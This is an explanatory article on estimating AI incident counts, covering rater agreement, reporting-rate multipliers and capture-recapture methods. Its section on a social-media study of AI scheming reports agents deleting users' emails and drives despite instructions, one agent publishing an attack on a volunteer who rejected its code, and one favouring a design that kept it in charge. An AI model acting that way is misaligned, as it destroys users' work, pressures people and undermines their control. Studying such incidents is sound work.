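Of the six entries in the AI Incident Database that were not about individuals, three described safety tests, in which testers drew out the harmful replies themselves. The other three were composite stories: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, OpenAI's statement about users with signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers.

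The last two accounted for almost all of the estimated harms, although one is about users and the other about chatbots. An analyst who assumes one victim per entry would therefore be roughly right for six of the 12 but could be off by tens of thousands for the others.

A database could publish both the number of entries and a range for the number of people affected, since neither 12 nor 110,025 is a good answer on its own. It could also mark the entries for which nobody can give a range. The AI Incident Database currently records who was harmed, but often only as a group, such as "patients" or "Facebook users".

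### How closely raters agree

When a tracker sorts incidents by severity or type, its counts also depend on who does the sorting. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between human annotators' classifications but did not remove them, partly because annotators have different personal and cultural experiences.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measured the differences in a small pilot. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and classified each one separately. For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, MIT used *quadratic weighted kappa*, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

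**κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

The agreement formula squares the distance between two ratings, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The reviewers' agreement was 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU AI Act but only 0.31 on severity. Their disagreement on severity was 69% as large as it would have been if each had assigned the same mix of ratings at random. A published count of "severe" AI incidents could change considerably if another equally qualified person did the rating.

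The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels for each incident, and MIT used these labels to test eight language models. On severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models agreed with the final labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level. MIT then had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the explanations behind the ratings and suggest clearer instructions. With these instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five sets of labels. MIT still needs to test the instructions on other incidents, because it developed them on the same 10.

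Matching the human level is also easier than it sounds. The reviewers' score measures their agreement with each other, while the models' scores measure agreement with labels that two people had already discussed and corrected. A single reviewer would probably also agree more with those labels than with the other reviewer.

Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing the correct classification. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time on average, and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. With a model like Haiku, part of any change between two versions of the tracker could come from rerunning the model.

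Mengesha and colleagues similarly checked the software they used to find matching entries. On two test questions, its decisions differed from human assessors' decisions no more than the assessors' decisions differed from one another. They call this a sanity check because the sample was too small to show that the software was as good as a person.

None of these tests can show whether an incident happened. MIT told its reviewers to rely only on the reports, not on anything else they knew, so if a newspaper got the story wrong, two careful reviewers could agree on the wrong label.

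### Collecting incidents from social media

When a coding assistant deletes a programmer's files, the programmer is more likely to post a screenshot than to hear from a journalist. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used such posts to look for *scheming*, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the intentions of its developers or users. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction, because it could be an early sign of scheming.

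They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and include either an image or a link to a shared chat. The posts then went through three more steps:

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search of X | 3,391,950 posts |
| A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
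| Claude Opus 4.6 read the text and images and scored the evidence out of 9 | 895 posts with a score of at least 5 |
| Software and researchers merged posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

To find duplicates, the software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were similar enough. The researchers checked 14 viral incidents by hand. A 60-day window catches many more late posts about an event than the OECD's four-day window, but it is also more likely to merge posts by two people who lost files to the same product in the same month. The researchers accept that their total could be slightly too high or too low.

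The posts revealed events that news-based trackers would mostly miss. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. Google's coding tool Antigravity was supposed to clear a cache but erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. Claude Code deleted the systems behind a website, along with two and a half years of students' work. In the highest-scoring case, a volunteer for matplotlib, a popular programming library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a blog post attacking the volunteer. Most of the harms were minor or easy to reverse, so few journalists would have covered them.

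Collecting reports faster and more widely means verifying them less thoroughly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a link to a chat on the company's own website, but a screenshot is easy to edit, and even a real one may leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. They told the scoring model to mark down jokes, advertisements and probable mistakes, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. They looked into the background of some cases themselves, but for the rest they relied on what the user had chosen to post.

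In several cases that evidence included a confession by the AI system. One agent recommended a design that kept it in charge and, when the user challenged this, blamed a "control bias". A language model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, and it may accept an accusation because the user seems convinced of it. A confession is therefore much weaker evidence than a log of what the system did.

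The total also depends heavily on the passing score, which was 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. The scoring rules allow a 5 when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are some doubts about credibility. A passing score of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a score of 7 only 30.

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 selected posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on the same kappa measure. Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' combined ratings, which is again an easier comparison than one person against another. The result is encouraging, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a rare error that would matter at this scale. If the model wrongly accepted one in 500 of the 183,420 posts it read, it would let in about 365 false reports, or 41% of the 895 that passed.

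Like the control incidents that US agencies ask companies to report, some of the 698 cases involved no harm, so they do not belong in the same total as news-based incidents. They also come from one platform, where programmers and people interested in AI safety are especially active.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can be sure that a medicine caused each reaction, but a cluster of similar reports can help the regulator decide what to investigate. Posts about AI could serve the same purpose. The researchers suggest contacting the person behind a post when a use of the data requires more certainty. If that person can supply the full logs, an editor could reclassify the incident from alleged to corroborated.

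## Scaling a count by the share of cases reported

A wider search finds more reports, but it can't find harms that nobody reported. One way to allow for those is to find out what share of harms get recorded and divide the count by it. If a city's police log 300 bicycle thefts in a year, and victims report 30% of thefts, the true number is about 1,000. In symbols:

**N = (C − F) ÷ p**

Analysts often ignore F, the false and duplicate entries, and multiply the whole count by 1/p. With a multiplier of 20, each false entry adds 20 harms that never happened to the estimate.

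The reporting rate, p, is hard to measure because doing so takes some knowledge of the harms that the record missed. Researchers can survey a random sample of people, asking whether they suffered the harm and whether they reported it. They can also run an audit, which means taking a complete list of known cases and checking how many appear in the record. A large enough survey can also estimate the number of victims directly, which makes the multiplier unnecessary.

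### How an error in the rate carries through

Suppose a database holds 1,000 genuine records. If 10% of harms get recorded, the true number is 10,000, but if only 2% do, it is 50,000. A difference of eight percentage points in the recording rate changes the estimate fivefold. The same difference would hardly matter if most harms were recorded, since rates of 82% and 90% give totals of 1,220 and 1,111.

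The margin of error is also larger above the estimate than below it. If an analyst counts 1,000 incidents and estimates that 5% of cases are reported, plus or minus three percentage points, the estimated total is 20,000, with a range from 12,500 to 50,000.

Low reporting rates are hard to measure. If a survey finds 500 victims and 24 of them complained, the rate is 4.8%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.2% to 7.0%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 14 to 31. If the harm affects one person in 100 each year, researchers would have to question about 50,000 people to find 500 victims.

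### Why one rate rarely fits

*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) is an unusually direct audit by Devesh Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He took nine completed fraud cases for which the authorities had the companies' own customer records. He counted the complaints about each company in Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools complaints to government agencies and to Better Business Bureaus, private bodies that handle complaints about businesses. Six of the nine cases show how much the results varied.

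| Case | Victims | Average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed company | 12.3 million | $40–90 | 0.35 | 2,900 |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | 2.0 million | $30–40 | 0.70 | 1,400 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | 304,000 | $60 | 3.5 | 290 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | 11,400 | $2,200 | 28 | 35 |
| PHLG (money transfers to impostors) | 2,600 | $500 | 109 | 9 |
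| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,800 | $2,800 | 144 | 7 |

The undisclosed company drew 4,271 complaints. Scaling these up with MoneyNow's multiplier would give about 30,000 victims instead of 12.3 million.

People complained far more often when they had lost a lot of money, but the size of the loss doesn't fully explain complaint rates. AdvStrategy and MoneyNow both sold business opportunities and cost their victims similar amounts, yet MoneyNow's victims were five times as likely to complain. Raval also included only companies with at least 150 complaints, so the audit provides little evidence about frauds that hardly anyone reports.

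Raval also estimated that complaints per victim fell by 61% as the share of black residents in an area rose from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. The gap appeared in cases with large losses as well as small ones, which counts against the idea that people didn't know they had been cheated or where to complain. After Raval weighted complaints to correct for this gap, heavily black areas had more than three times the fraud of areas with few black residents. Their raw complaint rates were only slightly higher, so a single national multiplier would have hidden that difference.

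Using one multiplier for both mild and severe harms can also distort the trend if their reporting rates differ. Suppose an AI product causes 1,000 serious injuries and 100,000 minor losses, and a database records half of the injuries and 1% of the losses. The database holds 500 injuries and 1,000 losses, so the overall multiplier is about 67. Next year the injuries double and nothing else changes. The database now holds 2,000 records, and the old multiplier gives a total of about 135,000, an apparent rise of 33%. The true total has risen by 1%, from 101,000 to 102,000. Separate multipliers of 2 for injuries and 100 for losses would give the correct total in both years and show that serious injuries had doubled.

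Each separate multiplier needs its own evidence, which leaves fewer cases for each survey or audit. For most AI harms, nobody has measured even one reporting rate.

### The investment-fraud estimate

Mengesha and colleagues used the method to estimate how many US residents lose money each year to online investment scams that use deepfakes (video, images or voices generated by AI). The AI Incident Database had only 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, so they used complaints that the public files with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

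The center received about 42,000 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a scammer typically contacts the victim by text message, social media or a dating app and steers them to a fake trading platform that displays invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands taxes and fees and then disappears.

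To account for victims who never complained, Mengesha and colleagues used the finding that 4.8% of consumer-fraud victims complain to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. That implies a multiplier of about 20, which gives roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. They rate their confidence in the harm trend as low and conclude that the evidence is too weak to say whether the risk per attempt is rising or falling. People can easily quote a figure like 1.24 million without those warnings, so its assumptions deserve a closer look.

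The 4.8% comes from *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021), which analysed surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. Complaint rates hardly changed between the three surveys, which is some reason to think they still hold. But the latest survey is eight years older than the 2025 complaints and predates today's AI tools.

The surveys also covered very different frauds, such as useless weight-loss products and bogus computer repairs. Around 20% of debt-relief victims complained to one of these bodies, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. Cryptocurrency investors probably lose far more than either group. The FBI's complainants reported losses of $7.228 billion in 2025, or about $117,000 per complaint, and Raval's audit suggests that people who lose large sums are more likely to complain. In the four cases where victims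 lost an average of $500 or more, 4.7% complained. That is close to Anderson's figure, but the individual cases ranged from 2.8% to 14.4%, and none involved losses near $117,000.

Another mismatch instead makes the estimate too low. The 4.8% includes complaints to any Better Business Bureau or government body, while the 62,000 complaints all went to the FBI. Anderson found that just over 2% of victims complained to a Better Business Bureau and 1.5% to a local authority. Less than 1% complained to a state or federal body, the group that includes the FBI. On that basis, the multiplier should be more than 100.

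| Share of victims who complain | Where the share comes from | Implied victims in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Debt-relief fraud (Anderson) | 310,000 |
| 14.4% | MoneyNow (Raval) | 430,000 |
| 4.8% | All frauds, any of these bodies (Anderson) | 1.3 million |
| 2.8% | AdvStrategy (Raval) | 2.2 million |
| 1% | All frauds, state or federal bodies only (Anderson, upper limit) | 6.2 million |

The losses can be used as a rough check. If victims lost an average of $117,000, 6.2 million of them would have lost about $730 billion, and even 1.24 million would have lost about $146 billion. The FTC's highest estimate for all consumer fraud in 2024 is $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Either the FBI hears about a much larger share of these scams than of ordinary consumer fraud, or the victims who don't complain lose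 far less than those who do.

The FBI seems to hear about larger cases than the FTC does. The FTC told Congress that people who reported investment scams to it in 2025 had lost over $10,000 on average, while the average for all investment complaints to the FBI was about $118,000. The two agencies may calculate their averages differently, but a gap this wide makes it risky to apply one agency's reporting rate to another's complaints.

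Some victims are missing from both the complaints and the surveys. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. That share won't hold for all victims, since the FBI was trying to reach people before they lost more money. Still, people who don't know about a fraud can't complain about it and probably won't mention it in a survey. A reporting rate from surveys will therefore tend to be too high, which makes the estimate of victims too low.

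Some of the complaints also shouldn't be counted for this purpose. The FBI warns that some people file more than once, and it accepts complaints from more than 200 countries, although the question was about US residents.

### How many of the scams used AI

The largest gap in the calculation is the evidence that AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up every complaint of cryptocurrency investment fraud because the FBI associates this kind of scam with AI-generated media. But only 6% of the FBI's investment-fraud complaints in 2025 (4,356 of 72,984) mentioned AI. Multiplying those 4,356 complaints by 20 gives about 87,000 victims, one-fourteenth of 1.24 million.

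The smaller figure isn't reliable either. The FBI applies its "AI related" label when a complaint refers to AI, so the label depends on what the victim noticed and wrote down. Someone who spent months exchanging messages with a chatbot may describe it as a person. And a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if the scammers used none.

The calculation really needs two rates, the share of victims who complain (p) and the share of complainants in AI cases who mention AI (q):

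**N = C ÷ (p × q)**

C is the number of complaints that mention AI. Using 87,000 as the answer assumes q is 100%. Using 1.24 million assumes that every cryptocurrency investment scam used a deepfake and that at most 7% of complainants mentioned AI. Nobody has measured q. A researcher could start by interviewing a random sample of complainants and examining their saved messages, videos and call recordings.

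With the lowest assumptions, the total could be 22,000 (20% of victims complain, and all AI cases mention AI), and with the highest it could be 6.2 million (1% complain, and every scam used AI). Few experts would defend either extreme, but the high figure is about 280 times the low one, and Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the gap reaches a factor of 100. The 1.24 million estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because victims with such large losses probably complain at a rate above 4.8%, and some of the scams must have used no deepfakes.

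### What a constant multiplier does to the trend

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a stable bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods. The algebra is short. With no false entries, the growth in the hidden total is:

**N₂ ÷ N₁ = (C₂ ÷ p₂) ÷ (C₁ ÷ p₁) = (C₂ ÷ C₁) × (p₁ ÷ p₂)**

If the reporting rate is the same in both years, whether 2% or 50%, the last term equals 1 and the hidden total grows exactly as fast as the count. Multiplying the count by a constant therefore adds no information about the trend beyond the raw count. If the reporting rate changes, the hidden total and the count grow at different rates.

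Complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% between 2024 and 2025. If 4.8% of victims complained in each year, the number of victims also rose by 48%. If the share who complained rose from 4.8% to 7.1%, the number of victims didn't change. If it fell to 4%, the number of victims rose by 78%.

Two other figures help to judge which is more likely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives 859,532 complaints of all kinds to the FBI's center in 2024. That total rose by only 17% in 2025, to 1,008,597, so a general increase in people's willingness to complain to the FBI is unlikely to explain the whole rise in complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud. But reported losses from that fraud grew by only 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 15%. Scammers may have taken less from each victim, or people with smaller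 losses may have started to complain, in which case p went up. The complaints alone don't show which of these happened.

A multiplier adds little information about change over time, though published estimates can obscure this. The Consumer Federation of America, in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), estimated true losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, up 25.8% from 2024. That is about 7.1 times the $20.9 billion that people reported to the FBI. Reported losses also rose by 26%, so the estimate's growth figure repeats what the FBI had already published.

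The federation's figure for fraud that used AI, $6.3 billion, is again about seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million. The multiplier should probably be larger for AI fraud, because victims have to notice the AI as well as complain. The $6.3 billion also overlaps with the $148.2 billion, because the FBI adds the label "AI related" to complaints it has already counted under another type of crime.

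A range makes the uncertainty easier to see. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) says that people aged 60 and over reported $2.4 billion in fraud losses in 2024, and estimates the true figure at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method. For 2023 the range was $7.1 billion to $61.5 billion, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Older adults total up to $61.5 billion in fraud loss, per FTC* (2024). If the FTC used the same methods in both years, the low estimate rose by 42% and the high one by 33%. These growth rates are fairly close, even though the high estimate for 2024 is about eight times the low one. Both rates would still be wrong if older people had become more willing to report fraud.

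Some officials would rather not produce such estimates. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended working towards a government-wide estimate of scams, but the FBI disagreed with the recommendation.

### What drug regulators have learned

Researchers have studied under-reporting for much longer in medicine than in AI. Doctors and patients send regulators voluntary reports of suspected side effects. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, searched for every study that had measured under-reporting in hospitals or general practice. In these studies, researchers looked intensively for side effects in a group of patients, then checked how many of those had been reported.

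Across 37 studies, a median of 94% of side effects went unreported, which implies a multiplier of about 17. For the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, and the multiplier from about 6 to 50. A regulator with 1,000 reports of a side effect could therefore have anywhere from 6,000 to 50,000 actual cases, and half of the studies fell outside that range. Quoting only the median would hide most of this variation. The audits may also have missed some side effects, in which case the true reporting rates were even lower.

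A 2009 review strongly linked under-reporting of adverse drug reactions to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes, and *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated that review. If knowledge and attitudes affect reporting this much, training a hospital's doctors to report may make its medicines appear more dangerous.

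The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns against using its adverse-event reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs. The FDA does not receive a report of every event, and the number it receives depends partly on publicity and on how long a drug has been on sale. A report also does not prove that the drug caused the problem. The FDA still uses the reports to decide what to investigate, as does the regulator behind Britain's Yellow Card scheme.

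The FDA's reasons for caution apply to AI too, since publicity affects which incidents people report, and a report that mentions AI does not prove that AI caused the harm.

Medicine has some advantages that AI lacks. A patient usually knows the name of the drug, a prescription records the dose and date, and a doctor can often examine the patient. Someone refused a loan because of a scoring model may have no comparable information. A drug's formula also stays the same for years, while an AI company can change its model several times a year, so a reporting rate measured for the old version may not apply to the new one.

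Small audits of AI systems are still possible. A hospital that uses an AI note-taking tool could compare the notes from 500 appointments with recordings, list the harmful errors and check which ones staff had reported. If it found 40 errors and staff had reported two, the reporting rate would be 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 2% or 15%, so the hospital would need a much larger sample to scale up its reports with confidence.

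## Estimating missed incidents from overlapping lists

The multiplier method depends on knowing what share of incidents people report. *Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two incomplete lists instead. If two teams search separately and find mostly the same incidents, they have probably found most of them, while little overlap suggests that many more are on neither list.

Biologists use the method to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. If 30% of the next catch has tags, the first catch probably contained about 30% of the fish in the lake. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661. Researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in a large program, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018).

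### The estimate from two lists

Suppose database A holds 300 incidents for one year, database B holds 200, and 60 are in both. A therefore contains 30% of B's incidents. If B's incidents are a fair sample of all incidents, A also contains about 30% of the total. Since A has 300, the total is about 1,000.

In symbols, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of incidents they share:

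**m ÷ n₂ ≈ n₁ ÷ N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. Here it gives 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000.

| | In B | Not in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Not in A | 140 | 560 (estimated) | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The two databases together hold 440 different incidents, which leaves 560 on neither list. This is the multiplier method with B as the audit of A, with the advantage that B doesn't have to be complete. The reporting rate is 30% and the multiplier is 3.3.

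The formula tends to give slightly too high a number when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

**N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = (301 × 201 ÷ 61) − 1 ≈ 991**

The usual standard error for this estimate is:

**√[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ ((m + 1)²(m + 2))] ≈ 94**

That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 807 to 1,175. The interval allows only for luck in which incidents happened to land on both lists. It makes no allowance for a mistaken assumption, and the method has four:

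- Both lists cover the same fixed set of incidents.
- The analyst correctly identifies which entries match.
- An incident on one list is neither more nor less likely to be on the other.
- Every incident has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The rows below differ only in how much the two lists overlap. In each row, 1,000 incidents happen a year and the lists have 300 and 200 entries.

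| What goes wrong | Shared entries | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 1,000 |
| Both databases follow the same news | 120 | 500 |
| The analyst misses 20 of the 60 matches | 40 | 1,500 |
| The analyst makes 20 false matches | 80 | 750 |
| Some incidents are much easier to find | 80 | 750 |
| The lists cover periods six months apart | 30 | 2,000 |

If the editors of both databases read the same newspapers, they will find many of the same incidents. If this raises the overlap to 120, the estimate halves to 500. That estimate is too low, but it looks more precise than the correct one because the interval for Chapman's version narrows to 456 to 542.

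The opposite can happen too. If B's editors concentrate on cases that A lacks, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

Analysts can easily miss matches between lists, because one database may name an incident after the company and another after the victim. Missing a third of the matches inflates the estimated total by 50%.

For the row on unequal chances, suppose 250 incidents are conspicuous and 750 are obscure. A contains 60% of the conspicuous ones and 20% of the obscure ones, while B contains 40% and 13%. Within each group, the lists are independent. But the conspicuous incidents are more likely to be on both, so the overlap is 80 and the estimate is 750. An analyst who can tell the groups apart can repair this by estimating each separately:

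- Conspicuous: 150 × 100 ÷ 60 = 250
- Obscure: 150 × 100 ÷ 20 = 750

Separate estimates can't account for incidents that have no chance of appearing on either list. If there were another 5,000 harms that nobody noticed, the two lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 1,000 when the true total was 6,000.

The last row of the table compares a list for January to December with one for July to the following June. Only the 500 incidents in the shared six months can appear on both lists, so the expected overlap is 500 × 30% × 20% = 30. The resulting estimate of 2,000 is higher than the 1,500 incidents that happened over the 18 months.

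Researchers could make this mistake with AI incidents because databases date them differently. The AI Incident Database uses the date of the incident, while the OECD monitor uses the date of the news report. Among incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' merged data for which both dates were known, the recorded date came a median of 117 days after the harm began. For a quarter of those incidents, the gap was at least 485 days, so the same event could easily fall in 2024 in one list and 2025 in another.

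Several of these errors can happen at once and partly cancel out. Shared news sources and missed matches push the estimate in opposite directions, so a plausible total is little evidence that the assumptions hold.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from three incomplete logs when the true number was known. When records had exact identifiers, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time in both test environments. When software matched records by what each action had done, this fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other. Another test used exact matching, but actions that one log could never record were also a fifth more likely to be missing from the others. The intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time in that test, and they were barely wider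 than before.

### Using more than two lists

A third list can correct some of the error caused by dependence between two lists. Suppose A and B follow the same news and share 120 incidents, while list C comes from an unrelated source and contains 10% of the incidents in A or B and 10% of those missing from both. The simplest correction is to combine A and B into one list of 380 incidents, so that their dependence no longer matters, and compare it with C. C has 100 incidents, 38 of which are in the combined list, so the estimate is 380 × 100 ÷ 38 = 1,000.

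This only works if the analyst knows which list is independent. Otherwise, analysts usually use a *log-linear model*, which starts from the number of incidents that appear on each combination of lists.

| On which lists | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 |
| A and B only | 108 |
| A and C only | 18 |
| B and C only | 8 |
| A only | 162 |
| B only | 72 |
| C only | 62 |
| None | Unknown |

The model describes the logarithm of each of these numbers as a sum:

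**log(expected number) = μ + list terms + pair terms + γ**

The baseline, μ, is the logarithm of the number on no list. Each list an incident is on adds a term for the size of that list. Each pair of lists it is on adds a term for the dependence between them, and γ applies only to incidents on all three. That makes eight unknowns (μ, three list terms, three pair terms and γ), but there are only seven known numbers. Analysts therefore normally set γ to zero, which gives:

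**Number on no list = (12 × 162 × 72 × 62) ÷ (108 × 18 × 8) = 558**

Adding the 442 recorded incidents brings the total to 1,000. Fitting the model reveals the dependence between A and B without anyone specifying it beforehand.

Setting γ to zero means assuming that A and B are as strongly linked among incidents on C as among incidents not on C. That is true in this example because I made C unrelated to the other lists, but it may not be true of real lists.

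If the link were twice as strong among the incidents on C, there would be 279 incidents on no list and 721 in total. If it were half as strong, there would be 1,116 on no list and 1,558 in total. The seven known numbers would be the same in both cases. A fourth list would let analysts estimate γ, but they would then need the same kind of assumption about all four lists together. Binette and Steorts quote earlier statisticians who wrote that the link between recorded and unrecorded cases "can neither be learned from data nor tested".

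In *latent-class models*, analysts assume that incidents fall into hidden groups, such as conspicuous and obscure, and that the lists are independent within each group. They then estimate the size of each group and the chance that an incident in it appears on each list. Even a model with two groups needs at least four lists, because three lists provide only seven counts and the model has eight unknowns. If the lists are also linked within a group, for example because their editors read the same newsletter, the estimate will still be wrong.

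A more modest option is a lower bound developed by the statistician Anne Chao. If many incidents are on exactly one list and few are on two, there are probably many on none. With S incidents recorded on t lists, f₁ of them on exactly one list and f₂ on exactly two, the bound is:

**N ≥ S + ((t − 1) ÷ t) × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)**

In the three-list example, f₁ is 296 and f₂ is 134, so the bound is 442 + 218 = 660, which is well below the true 1,000, as a lower bound should be. The formula allows for some incidents being harder to find than others, but it can fail if the lists differ greatly in size or tend to contain different kinds of cases.

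Analysts can also publish a range that allows for limited dependence between the lists, as *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) does. One way to measure dependence is an odds ratio, which is the odds that an incident on list A is also on list B, divided by the odds that an incident not on A is on B. For the two lists that share 120 incidents, a ratio of 1 (independence) gives a total of 500 and a ratio of 3 gives 740. The true ratio in that example is about 5, so a range that allowed for ratios up to 3 would still miss the correct total. Publishing a range is still more honest than publishing a single number, because readers can see and dispute the assumption about dependence.

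### Modern slavery and war deaths

The best-known recent use of the method is an estimate of modern slavery in Britain. The statistician Bernard Silverman used lists kept by the police, local authorities, charities and other bodies to estimate that there were 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013. The Home Office published the estimate as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

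These lists named 2,744 people, and only 221 of them (8%) were on more than one list. Binette and Steorts reprint the full table of overlaps in a version with five lists, so the two-list formula can be applied to one pair at a time.

| Pair of lists | People on both | Estimated victims |
|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and charities | 18 | 3,000 |
| Local authorities and police | 21 | 5,200 |
| Police and charities | 68 | 9,700 |
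| Police and government bodies | 81 | 11,600 |
| Charities and government bodies | 25 | 18,300 |
| Police and the public | 11 | 35,700 |
| Charities and the public | 1 | 190,500 |

Chance explains some of this spread, especially for the pair of lists that share only one person. But the lists can't all be independent. Local authorities and charities may refer people to each other, and members of the public may notice different kinds of exploitation from those the police find.

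A log-linear model can allow for such links, but someone has to choose which ones to include. Five lists form ten pairs, and the link within each pair can be included or left out, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, reanalysed the British estimate and found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers. Other methods of choosing a model could select one of those. A new Bayesian method gave more stable results, at least on the paper's examples, though stability doesn't show that an estimate is correct.

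Chao's formula is meant to give a lower bound, but for the same table it gives about 14,600, which is above the top of the official range. The formula doesn't suit the British lists because they ranged from 94 to 1,169 people and some overlapped very little.

Nobody knows the true number of victims, but researchers can check the method on part of the data. Binette and Steorts do this by treating a subset of known size as if it were the whole population. In a simple version, the 1,169 people on the police list are the population, and the other lists are used to estimate their number. Charities had 68 of them, government bodies had 81, and five were on both lists, which gives an estimate of 1,102, close to the true figure. The same check gives 405 for the 807 people on the government list, and 340 for the 567 on the charities' list. With only five people linking the lists, chance could account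 for part of the error, but an estimate that is 40% or 50% too low is a poor basis for a narrow range.

The statistician Patrick Ball and colleagues estimated in 2002 that about 10,400 people were killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Their four lists named about 4,400. Silverman reused the Kosovo data alongside three datasets on modern slavery and found that different ways of treating links between lists could substantially change the results.

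Counting incidents also doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because each incident can have many victims. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates both the number of unrecorded incidents and the deaths in them. The same difficulty applies to AI incidents. If 440 recorded incidents harmed five people each and 560 missing ones harmed one person each, the total is 2,760 people. Assuming that the missing incidents also harmed five people each would give 5,000.

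Statisticians have argued about the method for nearly two centuries. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave it up after a critic questioned its assumptions. In 1999 Richard Cormack wrote that many estimates in epidemiology were "not scientifically justified by the underlying data", and in 2019 Whitehead and colleagues raised much the same objections to the studies of modern slavery. Supporters reply that there is often no other way to estimate the size of a hidden population, since people held in forced labour, for example, rarely answer surveys. The British estimate was good evidence that the authorities knew of only a minority of victims, but much weaker evidence that the total lay between 10,000 and 13,000.

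### Overlap between AI incident databases

There appears to be no published capture-recapture estimate of the number of AI incidents. Several research teams have combined the main databases, but they removed or ignored duplicates and published the size of the merged set without the overlap between databases.

Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into 9,001 incidents. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 came from the OECD monitor. Estimating the total, including missed incidents, also requires knowing how many of the 2,872 were in the OECD monitor. If 500 were, the two-list formula would give a total of about 38,000. If 1,500 were, the total would be about 14,600. The team has released its data, so other researchers may be able to work out the actual overlap.

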